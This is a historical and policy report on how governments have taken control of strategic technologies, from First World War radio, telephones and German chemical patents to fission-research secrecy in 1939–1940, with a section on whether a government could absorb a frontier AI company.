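# How governments have taken control of strategic technologies, from wartime radio and the atomic bomb to frontier AI

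## What it means for a government to absorb a technology

Governments sometimes take control of technical work that a company, a university or a lone inventor began. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, in which the US Army built the atomic bomb during the Second World War from research that physicists had started on their own. Most cases are smaller and more routine, such as an order to keep a patent application secret or a contract that gives the military priority over a factory's other customers. All of them raise the question of what a state does when a private company holds a technology that the state considers decisive for its security.

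The question has come back with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Private companies developed these models, largely with private investors' money. Early in 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic quarrelled publicly over military use of Anthropic's models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the dispute as a contest over who sets the limits of such use. In this report, absorption means a government's taking control of technical work it did not control before, by any means from contract to ownership.

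### From research contract to legal monopoly

The lightest form is the research contract. The government pays for work it wants and gets some say in it, and the terms determine how much. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021), a survey of the US government's legal tools, contrasts a National Science Foundation grant, which gives officials little influence or access, with a classified Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency project, which gives them a great deal. The next lightest form is publication control, in which officials read research before it is published and ask researchers to cut or withhold parts of it. The US government has introduced such screening in cryptography and biotechnology. When screening is voluntary, it works only to the extent that researchers comply.

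A secrecy order leaves the inventor no such choice. The US Patent and Trademark Office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) sets out the steps. If the head of a government agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. The office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent while the order stands. The order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed a year at a time. An applicant may petition for permission to disclose the invention or to have the order lifted, but the patent office passes the petition to a defence agency to decide.

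These orders are common. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of patent office figures, lists 6,471 in force at the end of fiscal 2024. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in fiscal 2020. Some orders apply to private inventors without government funding. These made up 25 of the 125 new orders in fiscal 2023, but none in fiscal 2024.

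An export control leaves an invention with its owner, who can still make and sell it at home but needs a licence to send it abroad. The United States applies such controls across the supply chain for computer chips.

A priority order requires a firm to accept a government contract and fill it ahead of other work. The firm keeps its property and gets paid. In the US, Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president this power, which the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used for vaccine contracts during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on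 30 September 2026, but in October the second Trump administration was still turning to the act for money to raise refinery output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

A compulsory licence lets others use a patented invention without the owner's consent, usually for a fee. In a seizure, the government takes the patent itself or the business that owns it. During the First World War, the US Navy overrode radio patents, and the government seized the American subsidiaries of the German drug makers Merck and Bayer (Hanna, *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*).

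Minority stakes are in use again. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for grant money already allotted to the company, as Fortune (2025) reported. Intel's statement, quoted in OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), described the holding as passive. The government would have no board seat or special right to information, and would vote with Intel's board on most matters. It could still have influence in other ways, and some analysts wondered whether other companies would buy more Intel chips to please the president. It is also unclear how freely companies consent to these deals. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that the companies formally agreed, some perhaps under duress. In the case of U.S. Steel, the administration made clear that it would block a foreign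 takeover unless it got its stake. For AI, the idea has come from inside the industry. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, was floating 5% stakes in the leading AI companies for US public funds.

Under temporary operation, officials run a business for the length of an emergency. In September 1918 the War Department seized the gunmaker Smith & Wesson, which was fighting the National War Labor Board over dismissed workers. The Army's Ordnance Department ran the factory until early 1919. Ownership is permanent unless the government sells. In the 1930s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, bought most of the generating plant of the Tennessee Electric Power Company for about $78 million, and the private firm left the energy business in 1939.

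The most restrictive form is a legal monopoly, in which a statute reserves a whole field to the government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved atomic energy in this way, and made information about producing nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. Such a law applies even to people who have never worked for the government or sold it anything.

This ranking is approximate, because ranking by government ownership would give a slightly different order from ranking by government control. A secrecy order prevents a private inventor from publishing or obtaining a patent, while Intel operates much as it did before the government became a large shareholder.

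### Why "nationalisation" is too narrow a word

Nationalisation ordinarily means transferring a company or industry into government ownership. Of the forms above, only outright ownership and legal monopoly clearly fit, and temporary operation is a borderline case. Hanna counts temporary operation, defining nationalisation as bringing privately controlled assets under public authority whether or not ownership changes, but admits that this blurs the line. Smith & Wesson shows why someone might want the looser definition. It remained a private company on paper, but it accepted a profit limit of one dollar, signed its property over to the government and gave up nearly every operating decision.

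Others use "nationalisation" more broadly. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), which opposes state control of AI in any form, calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships "soft". "Soft nationalisation" is also the name of a forecast that the government will control private AI firms through rules, contracts, security demands and stakes without fully owning them.

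A word that covers both the US government's passive stake in Intel and its atomic monopoly does not help much with prediction. The Cairo Review proposes asking instead who has custody of an AI system, who may release it, who may use it, and who decides when those people disagree. A government could acquire all of these powers without owning a share, so asking only whether it would nationalise the company would miss the change.

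### Five questions for every case

We can compare cases as different as a patent and a power company by asking the same questions about each. What started the episode? Who held the knowledge, and who had paid for it? What did the government take (people, patents, facilities or information), and what legal instrument did it use? How did the episode end?

The American railways of 1917 are a good test case because nothing about them was secret. The country's entry into the First World War that April triggered the government takeover, at a time when the railway companies were short of money and poorly coordinated. Some refused to work with the government's coordinating board, and a strike loomed. The companies and their two million workers had the know-how. People disagreed about who had paid for the railways. Shareholders owned the lines, but a former senator later argued that public money had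 built so much of the network that the owners deserved no compensation.

The U.S. government took over the operation of the railroads during the First World War but left ownership with the private companies. President Wilson ordered the takeover by executive order in December 1917, under an Army funding law passed the year before. Some months later, Congress confirmed it in a statute that also set the owners' payment at their average net operating income over three prosperous years. After the war, the unions proposed that the government buy the railroads. Congress rejected the plan and returned the lines to their owners through the Transportation Act of 1920.

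The owners did not fight the takeover in court, as observers had expected them to. Hanna attributes this partly to the money. The questions about instrument and ending are therefore connected, since owners are much more likely to cooperate under a statute that pays them well and promises to return their property. The question about knowledge matters less for railways than for almost any other technology. The same crews, now better paid, ran the same trains on the same tracks, and the government did not have to learn anything that only a few people knew.

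### What a government could take from an AI company

A frontier AI company is harder for a government to absorb. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, a former engineer at one such lab, counts three or four American companies at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. They overtake one another within weeks. Their resources fall into four parts.

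The model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model, and a government could copy the weights without depriving the company of them. The weights lose value quickly, though. jhallard estimates that a model the government obtained today would fall behind the best within a quarter, and within a year perhaps behind what capable hobbyists run at home. The copied model would also still refuse whatever it was trained to refuse, and someone would have to train it further to remove those refusals.

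Training methods are the company's knowledge of how to make the next model, including datasets, code, design details, tests and the results of past experiments. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the most valuable of these "algorithmic secrets" and ask how companies and governments could protect them. Much of this knowledge is in documents, which a government could demand. Fischer and colleagues expected secrecy orders to do little in AI, because the orders apply only to patent applications and AI researchers put results online almost at once. Companies now guard their methods more closely, but secrecy orders still don't cover a method that a company keeps to itself without seeking a patent. Some of the most useful knowledge is also tacit, a practical skill that documents do not convey. According to jhallard, there is no settled recipe for a frontier model,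 and teams make costly decisions on judgement and luck.

Computing capacity means specialised chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity to run them. It is the part that most resembles the railways. jhallard thinks a government could redirect an existing data centre within weeks, whereas new chip orders take months or years. The government might have to deal with an owner other than the AI company, because AI companies depend on a handful of large cloud providers for much of their capacity.

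The staff of an AI company can leave. California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and many senior researchers are rich enough not to need the job. A government has some leverage over those on work visas, but much less over citizens. High pay may not solve the problem either. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but had not returned to the frontier when jhallard wrote. This is only one company, and it may have failed for other reasons.

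jhallard therefore concludes that a government that put heavy pressure on a frontier company would end up controlling a company no longer at the frontier. The argument is a thought experiment, and jhallard used to work with the people the essay calls irreplaceable. It also assumes that the companies depend on their researchers, which jhallard expects to become less true as the companies automate their own research. A company that depends on 15 executives and a great deal of software would be much easier to take over than one that depends on 200 researchers who can resign.

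### Why the famous cases mislead

Estimates of the odds of a takeover based on history are prone to selection bias. Writers remember the atomic bomb as a precedent because the government took charge of it. Technologies that officials thought important but left in private hands seldom appear in lists of precedents, because there was no takeover for historians to explain. Hanna's survey deliberately includes only cases in which ownership or control clearly shifted.

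Some invented numbers show how large the distortion can be. Suppose that governments judged 40 technologies decisive for security and took control of 8, a rate of 20%. Suppose that writers on the subject discuss 7 of those 8 but only 4 of the 32 that stayed private. A reader then finds 11 precedents, 7 of them takeovers, and calculates a rate of 64%.

Nobody has a complete count of the cases, but there are signs that many are missing. Thierer writes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. If that is even roughly right, calls for control far outnumber takeovers. Hanna also describes times when the US government did not take control. President Ulysses Grant and several postmasters general wanted to nationalise the telegraph in the nineteenth century, but no such takeover came until 1918. During the Great Depression, when one might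 have expected it, the government did not attempt a broad nationalisation of existing companies.

Secrecy distorts the sample in the opposite direction. Thousands of inventions are currently under secrecy orders, so outsiders cannot examine them as precedents. The same is true of classified contracts. A count based on published histories will therefore tend to overstate the chance of an open seizure and understate how often governments use less visible forms of control.

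## Radio, telephones and German patents in the First World War

The closest early parallels to a government takeover of AI companies come from the First World War, because private firms had already built and sold the technology before officials wanted it. The US government took over commercial radio stations and the telephone and telegraph networks, pushed aircraft makers into sharing their patents, and confiscated thousands of German chemical patents. By the spring of 1920, the telephones and the largest radio stations were under private control again, and a private foundation was licensing the chemical patents.

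### Why the Navy wanted radio

Before the war, commercial radio mostly carried telegraph messages between ships and the shore. The Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America (American Marconi), a subsidiary of British Marconi, dominated the American business. The Navy had been at odds with it since 1899, when the company offered to lease radio sets but would not sell them. According to *The Navy and the Patent Situation* (Howeth, 1963), a chapter of the Navy's official history of its communications, the standard lease also barred customers from exchanging messages with stations that used other makers' equipment.

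Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels wanted control of radio for two reasons. Radio signals spread in all directions, so stations in the same area interfered with one another, and he concluded that radio was a "natural Government monopoly". He also feared powerful stations controlled by companies under foreign influence. Both arguments appear in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), a letter he drafted that March but marked "Do not send".

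The interference was real, but it showed only that someone had to decide who could transmit on which frequency. Edward Nally, American Marconi's general manager, complained in 1916 that officials wanted to limit the number of stations instead of researching the causes of interference. Congress eventually chose licensing in a 1927 law, which left commercial radio in private hands. Daniels had better evidence for the worry about foreign ownership. During the war, the US Shipping Board, which ran the government's merchant ships, asked American Marconi to swear that US citizens owned more than half its stock, and the company could not do so.

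Daniels had sought a government radio monopoly before the United States entered the war. In December 1916 he backed a bill from Congressman Joshua Alexander and urged Congress to buy every commercial station within two years, as Howeth recounts in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (1963). American Marconi and many radio engineers fought the bill, which was still in committee when the United States broke off relations with Germany early in 1917.

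### From wartime control to purchase

During the war, Daniels got much of what Congress had not given him. The radio act of 1912 already allowed the president to close stations or take them over in wartime, with compensation for the owners. Wilson used this power on 6 April 1917, the day the country entered the war. His order, published by the U.S. State Department as *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), directed the Navy to take over the stations it needed and allowed it to close the rest. The Navy took over 59 commercial stations, according to the editors of Daniels's letter.

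The Navy left the equipment makers in private hands. The U.S. Navy's *Radio Telegraphy* explains that its engineering bureau judged it better to use existing companies and their engineers than to start a new organisation in the middle of a war. The Navy depended on these firms for its most powerful equipment. The Federal Telegraph Company of California was the only supplier of high-power arc transmitters, and General Electric built the machine that made the station at New Brunswick, New Jersey, the best the Navy operated.

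Even so, contracts gave the Navy a good deal of power over the companies. Howeth's *Procurement and Installation of Radio Equipment During World War I* (1963) reports that officials assigned each product to particular manufacturers and threatened to cancel the contracts of firms that tried to hire away other firms' engineers. When only one company could make an item, the Navy told it to give a second company the information needed to produce it. A few companies objected until officials suggested that the government might run their factories.

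The Navy's control of the stations would end soon after the war, so it began to buy them. On 15 May 1918 it paid $1.6 million for Federal Telegraph's stations and patents to keep them from British Marconi. The story of a Marconi bid came from Federal's own representatives, who were anxious to sell. *Arc of Empire* (2017), a history of Federal, attributes the company's success to Navy contracts from 1913, State Department support and technology from the government's Bureau of Standards.

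The Marconi purchase was larger. It began when Stanford Hooper, the officer who ran the Navy's radio division for much of the war, persuaded the Shipping Board to let the Navy equip the board's new ships with radio. Officially, this was to stop the board's orders from competing with military ones. Howeth believes the real aim was to weaken American Marconi and help Daniels towards a monopoly, but a Navy radio expert who knew Hooper thought protecting the military orders came first.

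In 1918 Hooper got the government to buy the leased radio sets on 330 ships. American Marconi refused to sell its ship sets unless the Navy bought its coastal stations too. The Navy agreed and completed the deal on 30 November 1918, 19 days after the armistice. American Marconi kept only four high-power stations for ocean traffic, and the Navy was still operating those. The Navy now owned all but 16 of the country's commercial shore stations, according to the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918).

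### Congress refuses a monopoly

Daniels still needed a law, because without one American Marconi could build new stations once the wartime powers lapsed. In December 1918 he again asked Congress for a permanent monopoly, and the purchases counted against him. Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania protested that Daniels "took over the commercial systems without the consent of Congress", after the committee had declined to approve such a purchase.

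American Marconi led the opposition, and the Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses. Howeth attributes the bill's defeat in large part to the election. But the committee voted unanimously to shelve the bill on 16 January 1919, before the new Congress had met, so members of Daniels's own party had also turned against it.

Daniels kept asking for a monopoly until he left office, while most other Navy officials began to favour a strong American company. In July 1919 Wilson approved returning the stations to their owners on 1 March 1920. The Navy kept the coastal stations it had bought, and Congress let it carry private messages in places without adequate commercial service.

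### How the Navy helped to create RCA

The Navy still worried about the high-power stations, which would go back to a British-controlled company. Early in 1919 British Marconi offered General Electric about $3 million for 24 Alexanderson alternators, the type of transmitter used at New Brunswick, and wanted exclusive use of the machine. General Electric had spent more than $1 million developing the alternator and had no comparable American customer.

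The Navy persuaded General Electric to drop the sale. On 7 and 8 April, Hooper and Rear Admiral William Bullard met the company's directors in New York and argued that the alternators would give Britain a monopoly of world communications. Bullard also told Owen Young, the director handling the matter, that President Wilson wanted an American radio company. Howeth's *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (1963) reconstructs the meeting. A naval participant's account in the magazine *Radio Broadcast* credits Young with deciding that it would be unpatriotic to continue.

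General Electric now had an expensive machine and no buyer, so the officers suggested that it enter the radio business itself. Together they drafted a charter for a new company, under which the Navy would ask Congress to give the company a monopoly of long-distance radio. Daniels would not sign without consulting the cabinet and Congress, and General Electric went ahead without the charter. British Marconi sold its shares in American Marconi that September, partly because its officials thought Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations in the United States.

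General Electric incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October 1919. The new company took over American Marconi's stations, patents and staff. Its rules barred foreigners from serving as directors or officers and limited them to 20% of the voting stock. At the board's invitation, Wilson approved Bullard as the government's representative at its meetings.

The Navy had removed the British owners but soon found it had little control over their successor, RCA. RCA gained a monopoly on sales of the three-element vacuum tube, which amplified weak signals, and refused to supply shipowners who did not also take its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper protested in December 1920, and a month later he complained that RCA's staff had begun to dictate the details of the Navy's own equipment. The Federal Trade Commission eventually found that RCA had a virtual monopoly of the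 industry, according to Time's *A Radio Monopoly?*.

### A year under the Post Office

The telephone and telegraph networks were a much bigger business than radio, but the military case for taking them over was weaker. Congress authorised the takeover in July 1918, Wilson proclaimed control of every system in the country on 22 July, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson took charge at the end of the month. Purple Motes' blog post *government takeover of all telephone systems* accepts that the railways, which the government was already running, relied on the telegraph, but it finds no wartime need that clearly justified taking all the telephones.

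Supporters of public ownership had wanted such a step for years. Britain's Post Office had taken over the inland telegraph in 1870 and bought the last large private telephone company in 1912, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office*. In the United States, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, had stayed private by accepting government supervision in 1913. Burleson now promised the public better service, an argument for public ownership in peacetime as much as in war.

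The companies kept their shareholders and most of their managers, and the government paid them for the use of their property. But Burleson now had to answer for the prices and wages of a service that millions of people used every day. He raised long-distance rates and introduced a charge for connecting a new telephone. In April 1919, telephone operators across New England went on strike for higher pay. States that normally regulated local rates went to court to stop some of the rate increases, but lost in the Supreme Court that June.

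To keep the networks, the government would have had to buy them. *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, a wartime paper in favour of permanent ownership, put the physical value of AT&T's Bell System at about $1.2 billion and that of the other telephone companies at up to $400 million. The total is a thousand times what the Navy paid for Federal Telegraph. The Navy had made its purchases without asking Congress first, but the government could not have bought the telephone system that way.

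Congress ordered the networks' return in July 1919, a year after the takeover. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, draw two further lessons from the government's decision to give up control: war is a limited justification for extraordinary measures, and governments have difficulty overseeing an industry that needs heavy investment while its technology is changing fast. AT&T benefited from the market that followed, in which, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School, public authorities oversaw the company's rates and service but restricted or even prohibited local competition.

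### Breaking patent deadlocks in radio and aircraft

Different firms held the patents on different parts of a radio, so a company with a factory could still lack the right to make a good one. In September 1916 a court ruling left both American Marconi and its rival Lee de Forest unable to make the three-element tube without the other's consent. A 1910 law let patent owners sue the government for compensation. Manufacturers took this to mean that they could not themselves be sued over military orders, so they supplied the Navy with equipment that infringed other firms' patents.

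In March 1918 the Supreme Court held that manufacturers were liable for patent infringement after all, and the manufacturers threatened to stop production. Franklin Roosevelt, then acting Navy secretary, promised de Forest's company in writing that the government would take on some of the responsibility. In July Congress changed the law so that the owner of a patent used in government work could sue only the government, for "reasonable and entire compensation". The change in effect gave the government a compulsory licence to the patents used in everything the military bought.

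After the war, seven firms claimed a total of $14.9 million from the government, and 17 others claimed unspecified amounts. A government board recommended awards of about $2.9 million in 1921, but Congress left the matter to the courts. The Marconi claims lasted until 1943 and ended in a payment far below the board's figure.

Aircraft makers had a similar problem, since the successor to the Wright brothers' company and the firm founded by Glenn Curtiss both held patents that other manufacturers needed. In March 1917 Congress set aside $1 million to buy the essential patents or take them by condemnation, a legal process that forces an owner to sell to the government. The government never had to use condemnation. That July the manufacturers formed a patent pool, the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, whose members could use one another's patents for a flat fee of $200 per aircraft. Most of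 the fees went to the Wright and Curtiss companies.

The pool lasted until an antitrust case ended it in 1975. The wartime arrangement for radio covered only government orders, so the deadlock returned as soon as companies wanted to sell to the public. In January 1920 the Navy wrote to General Electric and AT&T, urging them to share their tube patents. They agreed that July, which helped give RCA its monopoly on tube sales.

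### German chemical patents

Confiscating enemy companies' patents was politically easier. German firms had received 70% of US patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910, and American industry lagged well behind in making these chemicals. On 6 October 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let American firms use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort. In March 1918 an amendment allowed the Alien Property Custodian, the official in charge of enemy assets, to sell the patents, and a week before the armistice Congress authorised the confiscation of all enemy-owned patents. On the day it passed the original act, Congress also gave the Patent Office a wartime power to keep inventions secret, which Congress revived in 1940.

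The custodian sold the chemical patents cheaply to the Chemical Foundation, a private body set up to license them to American companies. A later administration sued to undo the sale, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1926. Licences were open to any genuine American firm on equal terms, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*. Most of the licences date from 1919 to 1922, too late to help the war effort.

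Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used the episode to test whether access to foreign patents encourages or discourages invention at home. They collected 128,953 US patents granted between 1875 and 1939 in 19 classes of chemistry, which the Patent Office divides into 7,248 narrow subclasses. American firms had licensed at least one confiscated patent in 336 of these. The economists then compared the change in patenting by American inventors in the 336 subclasses with the change in the others:

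effect = (after − before, with licences) − (after − before, without licences)

The subtraction removes influences that affected all organic chemistry, such as tariffs and better scientific training. Subclasses with a licence gained about 0.15 more domestic patents a year than the others, which is nearly 25% of the average of 0.62. The study's headline estimate is a 20% rise.

Companies chose which patents to license, so the two groups might have diverged even without licensing. American firms may have sought licences where demand was already high, which would exaggerate the effect, or where they were weakest, which would understate it. Moser and Voena therefore ran the same test on French inventors, who could not obtain the licences, and found no effect. Another test, using all the patents that firms could have licensed, suggested that the main estimate was, if anything, too low.

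The rise in domestic patents became statistically significant only in 1927 and was strongest for patents granted after 1931. Through the 1930s, the subclasses with licences produced nearly 60% more domestic patents a year. Allowing for the two or three years between application and grant, the largest effects began six to nine years after most of the licensing.

The confiscated documents did not contain everything a manufacturer needed to know. In a 1923 court case, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried to make the gout drug cinchophen from a German patent and failed. The German company BASF had left critical details out of its patent application for the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process. A government that seized an AI company's notes on training methods could have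 the same problem, though it would not have this problem with the model weights.

Firms seem to have learned mainly by making the chemicals themselves. Moser and Voena found that Du Pont's own licences had roughly four times as much effect on its patenting as licences held by other firms.

The confiscation does not seem to have discouraged German inventors. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that compulsory licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany, and German firms were patenting in the United States again in the 1920s.

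## Physicists censor themselves, 1939–1942

In the First World War, the US government took over technology that companies were already selling. Control of nuclear research began with the physicists themselves. In early 1939 no government had asked for an atomic bomb, and the people who understood how one might work were university physicists with little money. Some of them tried to stop publication in their own field. Their first attempt failed in April 1939, but a second, a year later, kept most American work on the subject out of the journals until after the war.

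### Why a count of neutrons mattered

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a uranium nucleus could split in two when struck by a neutron, an uncharged particle from another nucleus. Each split, or fission, releases a large amount of energy for a single atom. If it also releases neutrons, those can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, in a chain reaction.

Whether the reaction keeps going depends on a simple product:

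k = neutrons released per fission × share of them that cause another fission

The remaining neutrons escape or are absorbed by other atoms. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is 2, a single fission leads to more than a million in the twentieth generation.

A government deciding whether to spend money on uranium therefore needed to know how many neutrons each fission released. If the number was two, half of the neutrons had to cause another fission to keep a chain reaction going, which looked barely possible. If it was 3.5, fewer than a third had to. The true value is about 2.5, but early in 1939 nobody knew it, and few laboratories could measure it.

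### Szilard's first attempt

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and had patented the idea. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers share dangerous results only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, suspected him of wanting money from the patent, and considered secrecy alien to science.

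After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried again in New York. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to pass the idea on to Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived there from Fascist Italy. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask why, Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard recalled in his reminiscences, in *The Intellectual Migration*, that both sides were trying to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

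On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French team working on fission. Szilard warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication and that he would cable if they decided to, but he did not ask Joliot to withhold anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot's colleague Lew Kowarski later recalled that the French assumed Szilard's group had dropped the idea.

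On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected neutrons from fission at Columbia, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with $2,000 borrowed from a friend. Fermi's group confirmed the result by another method. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia.

Szilard and Fermi then met Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, in Washington to decide whether the journal should print the papers. Szilard and Teller opposed publication. Fermi favoured it, but after a long argument he agreed to go along with the majority.

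Almost at once they learned that Joliot's team had published a note in *Nature*, dated 18 March, reporting that fission releases neutrons. Fermi concluded there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to join them, because they would know his results and he would not know theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

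While Pegram hesitated, Szilard's friends organised support. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Joliot's colleague Hans Halban with a plan. Laboratories would keep sending papers to journals, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, authors would share manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Authors could still prove who had made a discovery first, because the journals would have the papers on file.

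Two prominent British physicists promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, who doubted that secrecy would work, drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined the plan, as did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington that had also seen neutrons from uranium.

### One laboratory refuses

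Joliot's team replied around 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news agency, Science Service, had already reported the Carnegie group's work. Szilard answered that the neutrons the Carnegie group had observed were a harmless side effect, emitted seconds after fission. Joliot then cabled that he favoured publishing.

Accounts differ on why Joliot refused. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, blames a letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart emphasises Science Service, which also wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of American work. Joliot's own explanation is closer to Weart's. He wrote to Szilard on 19 April that he was refusing only because journals and newspapers had already explained the energy implications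 of fission. He accepted an agreement in principle, provided that it covered every laboratory capable of doing the work.

His colleagues recalled other motives years afterwards. The team feared that rivals would publish first and take the credit, and that the French would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that an unprecedented pact would hold when, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it. These are late recollections, but Joliot had good reason not to mention a race for credit in a letter to a competitor.

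A single laboratory could defeat the plan. Once one team published, German physicists could read the result, and the other teams would have given up the credit for nothing. A team with a discovery ready to print therefore had the strongest reason to publish, and its rivals had to assume that it might. Eugene Wigner, another of Szilard's Hungarian friends, had warned a British colleague that American scientists could suffer if they kept quiet while others published.

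Pegram soon decided that secrecy was hopeless. According to Szilard, a misunderstanding also influenced him. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist at the University of Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that they had leaked. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, after Goldhaber promised to keep them secret. The *Physical Review* printed the Columbia papers on 15 April.

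A week later *Nature* published the French team's count of between three and four neutrons per fission. The figure was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. According to Badash, Hodes and Tiddens in *Nuclear Fission* (1986), physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German education ministry and the War Office within days. On 29 April a conference called by the ministry decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. By 26 April a British government minister was already asking colleagues to obtain Belgian uranium.

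Weart thinks Szilard nearly succeeded, since only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing this kind of experiment. Badash and colleagues are more doubtful that secrecy could have worked, because independent discovery is common in science and American newspapers had been covering fission since January. French cooperation would probably have delayed the German programme rather than prevented it. Even a delay of some months might have mattered, because the German army already had an office for nuclear research when war broke out in September.

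### Holding back papers one at a time

Once the war began, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists carried on. Szilard hoped for help from the Advisory Committee on Uranium, which President Roosevelt had set up after a letter from Albert Einstein. Szilard suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing before they had established their reputations. But the committee, chaired by Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards, did very little. At its meeting on 27 April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, attending as an observer, suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

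In February Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor and asked Tate not to print them yet. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was in proof.

The most valuable secret was a measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. That spring Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbed so few that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as the moderator. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had allowed publication a year earlier, now asked Fermi to withhold the measurement, and Fermi agreed.

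German physicists measured carbon later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is the best evidence that the physicists' silence made a difference, but one accurate German measurement would have made the secret useless.

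Self-censorship could also fail because authors did not always recognise which results were dangerous. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. This was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley describing the first step of the same process. They had not seen their work's connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested against the letter's publication.

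### The Reference Committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and Wigner and was already working on a more systematic method. In April 1940, at a meeting of the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, he proposed a committee to control publication in all American scientific journals. Some members were sceptical, but Breit recalled in an interview, Weart's *Gregory Breit* (1975), that one of them later admitted to having been wrong.

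The council set up a Reference Committee under the mathematician Luther Eisenhart to cover every field of possible military interest. Breit chaired its first subcommittee, on uranium, but described its subject as isotopes to avoid the word "uranium". The other members were Briggs, Pegram, Wigner, Jesse Beams and Harold Urey.

An editor who was unsure whether to publish a paper sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to the whole subcommittee for comment and then told the editor whether to print it. If the paper was sensitive, only a limited number of researchers saw it. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

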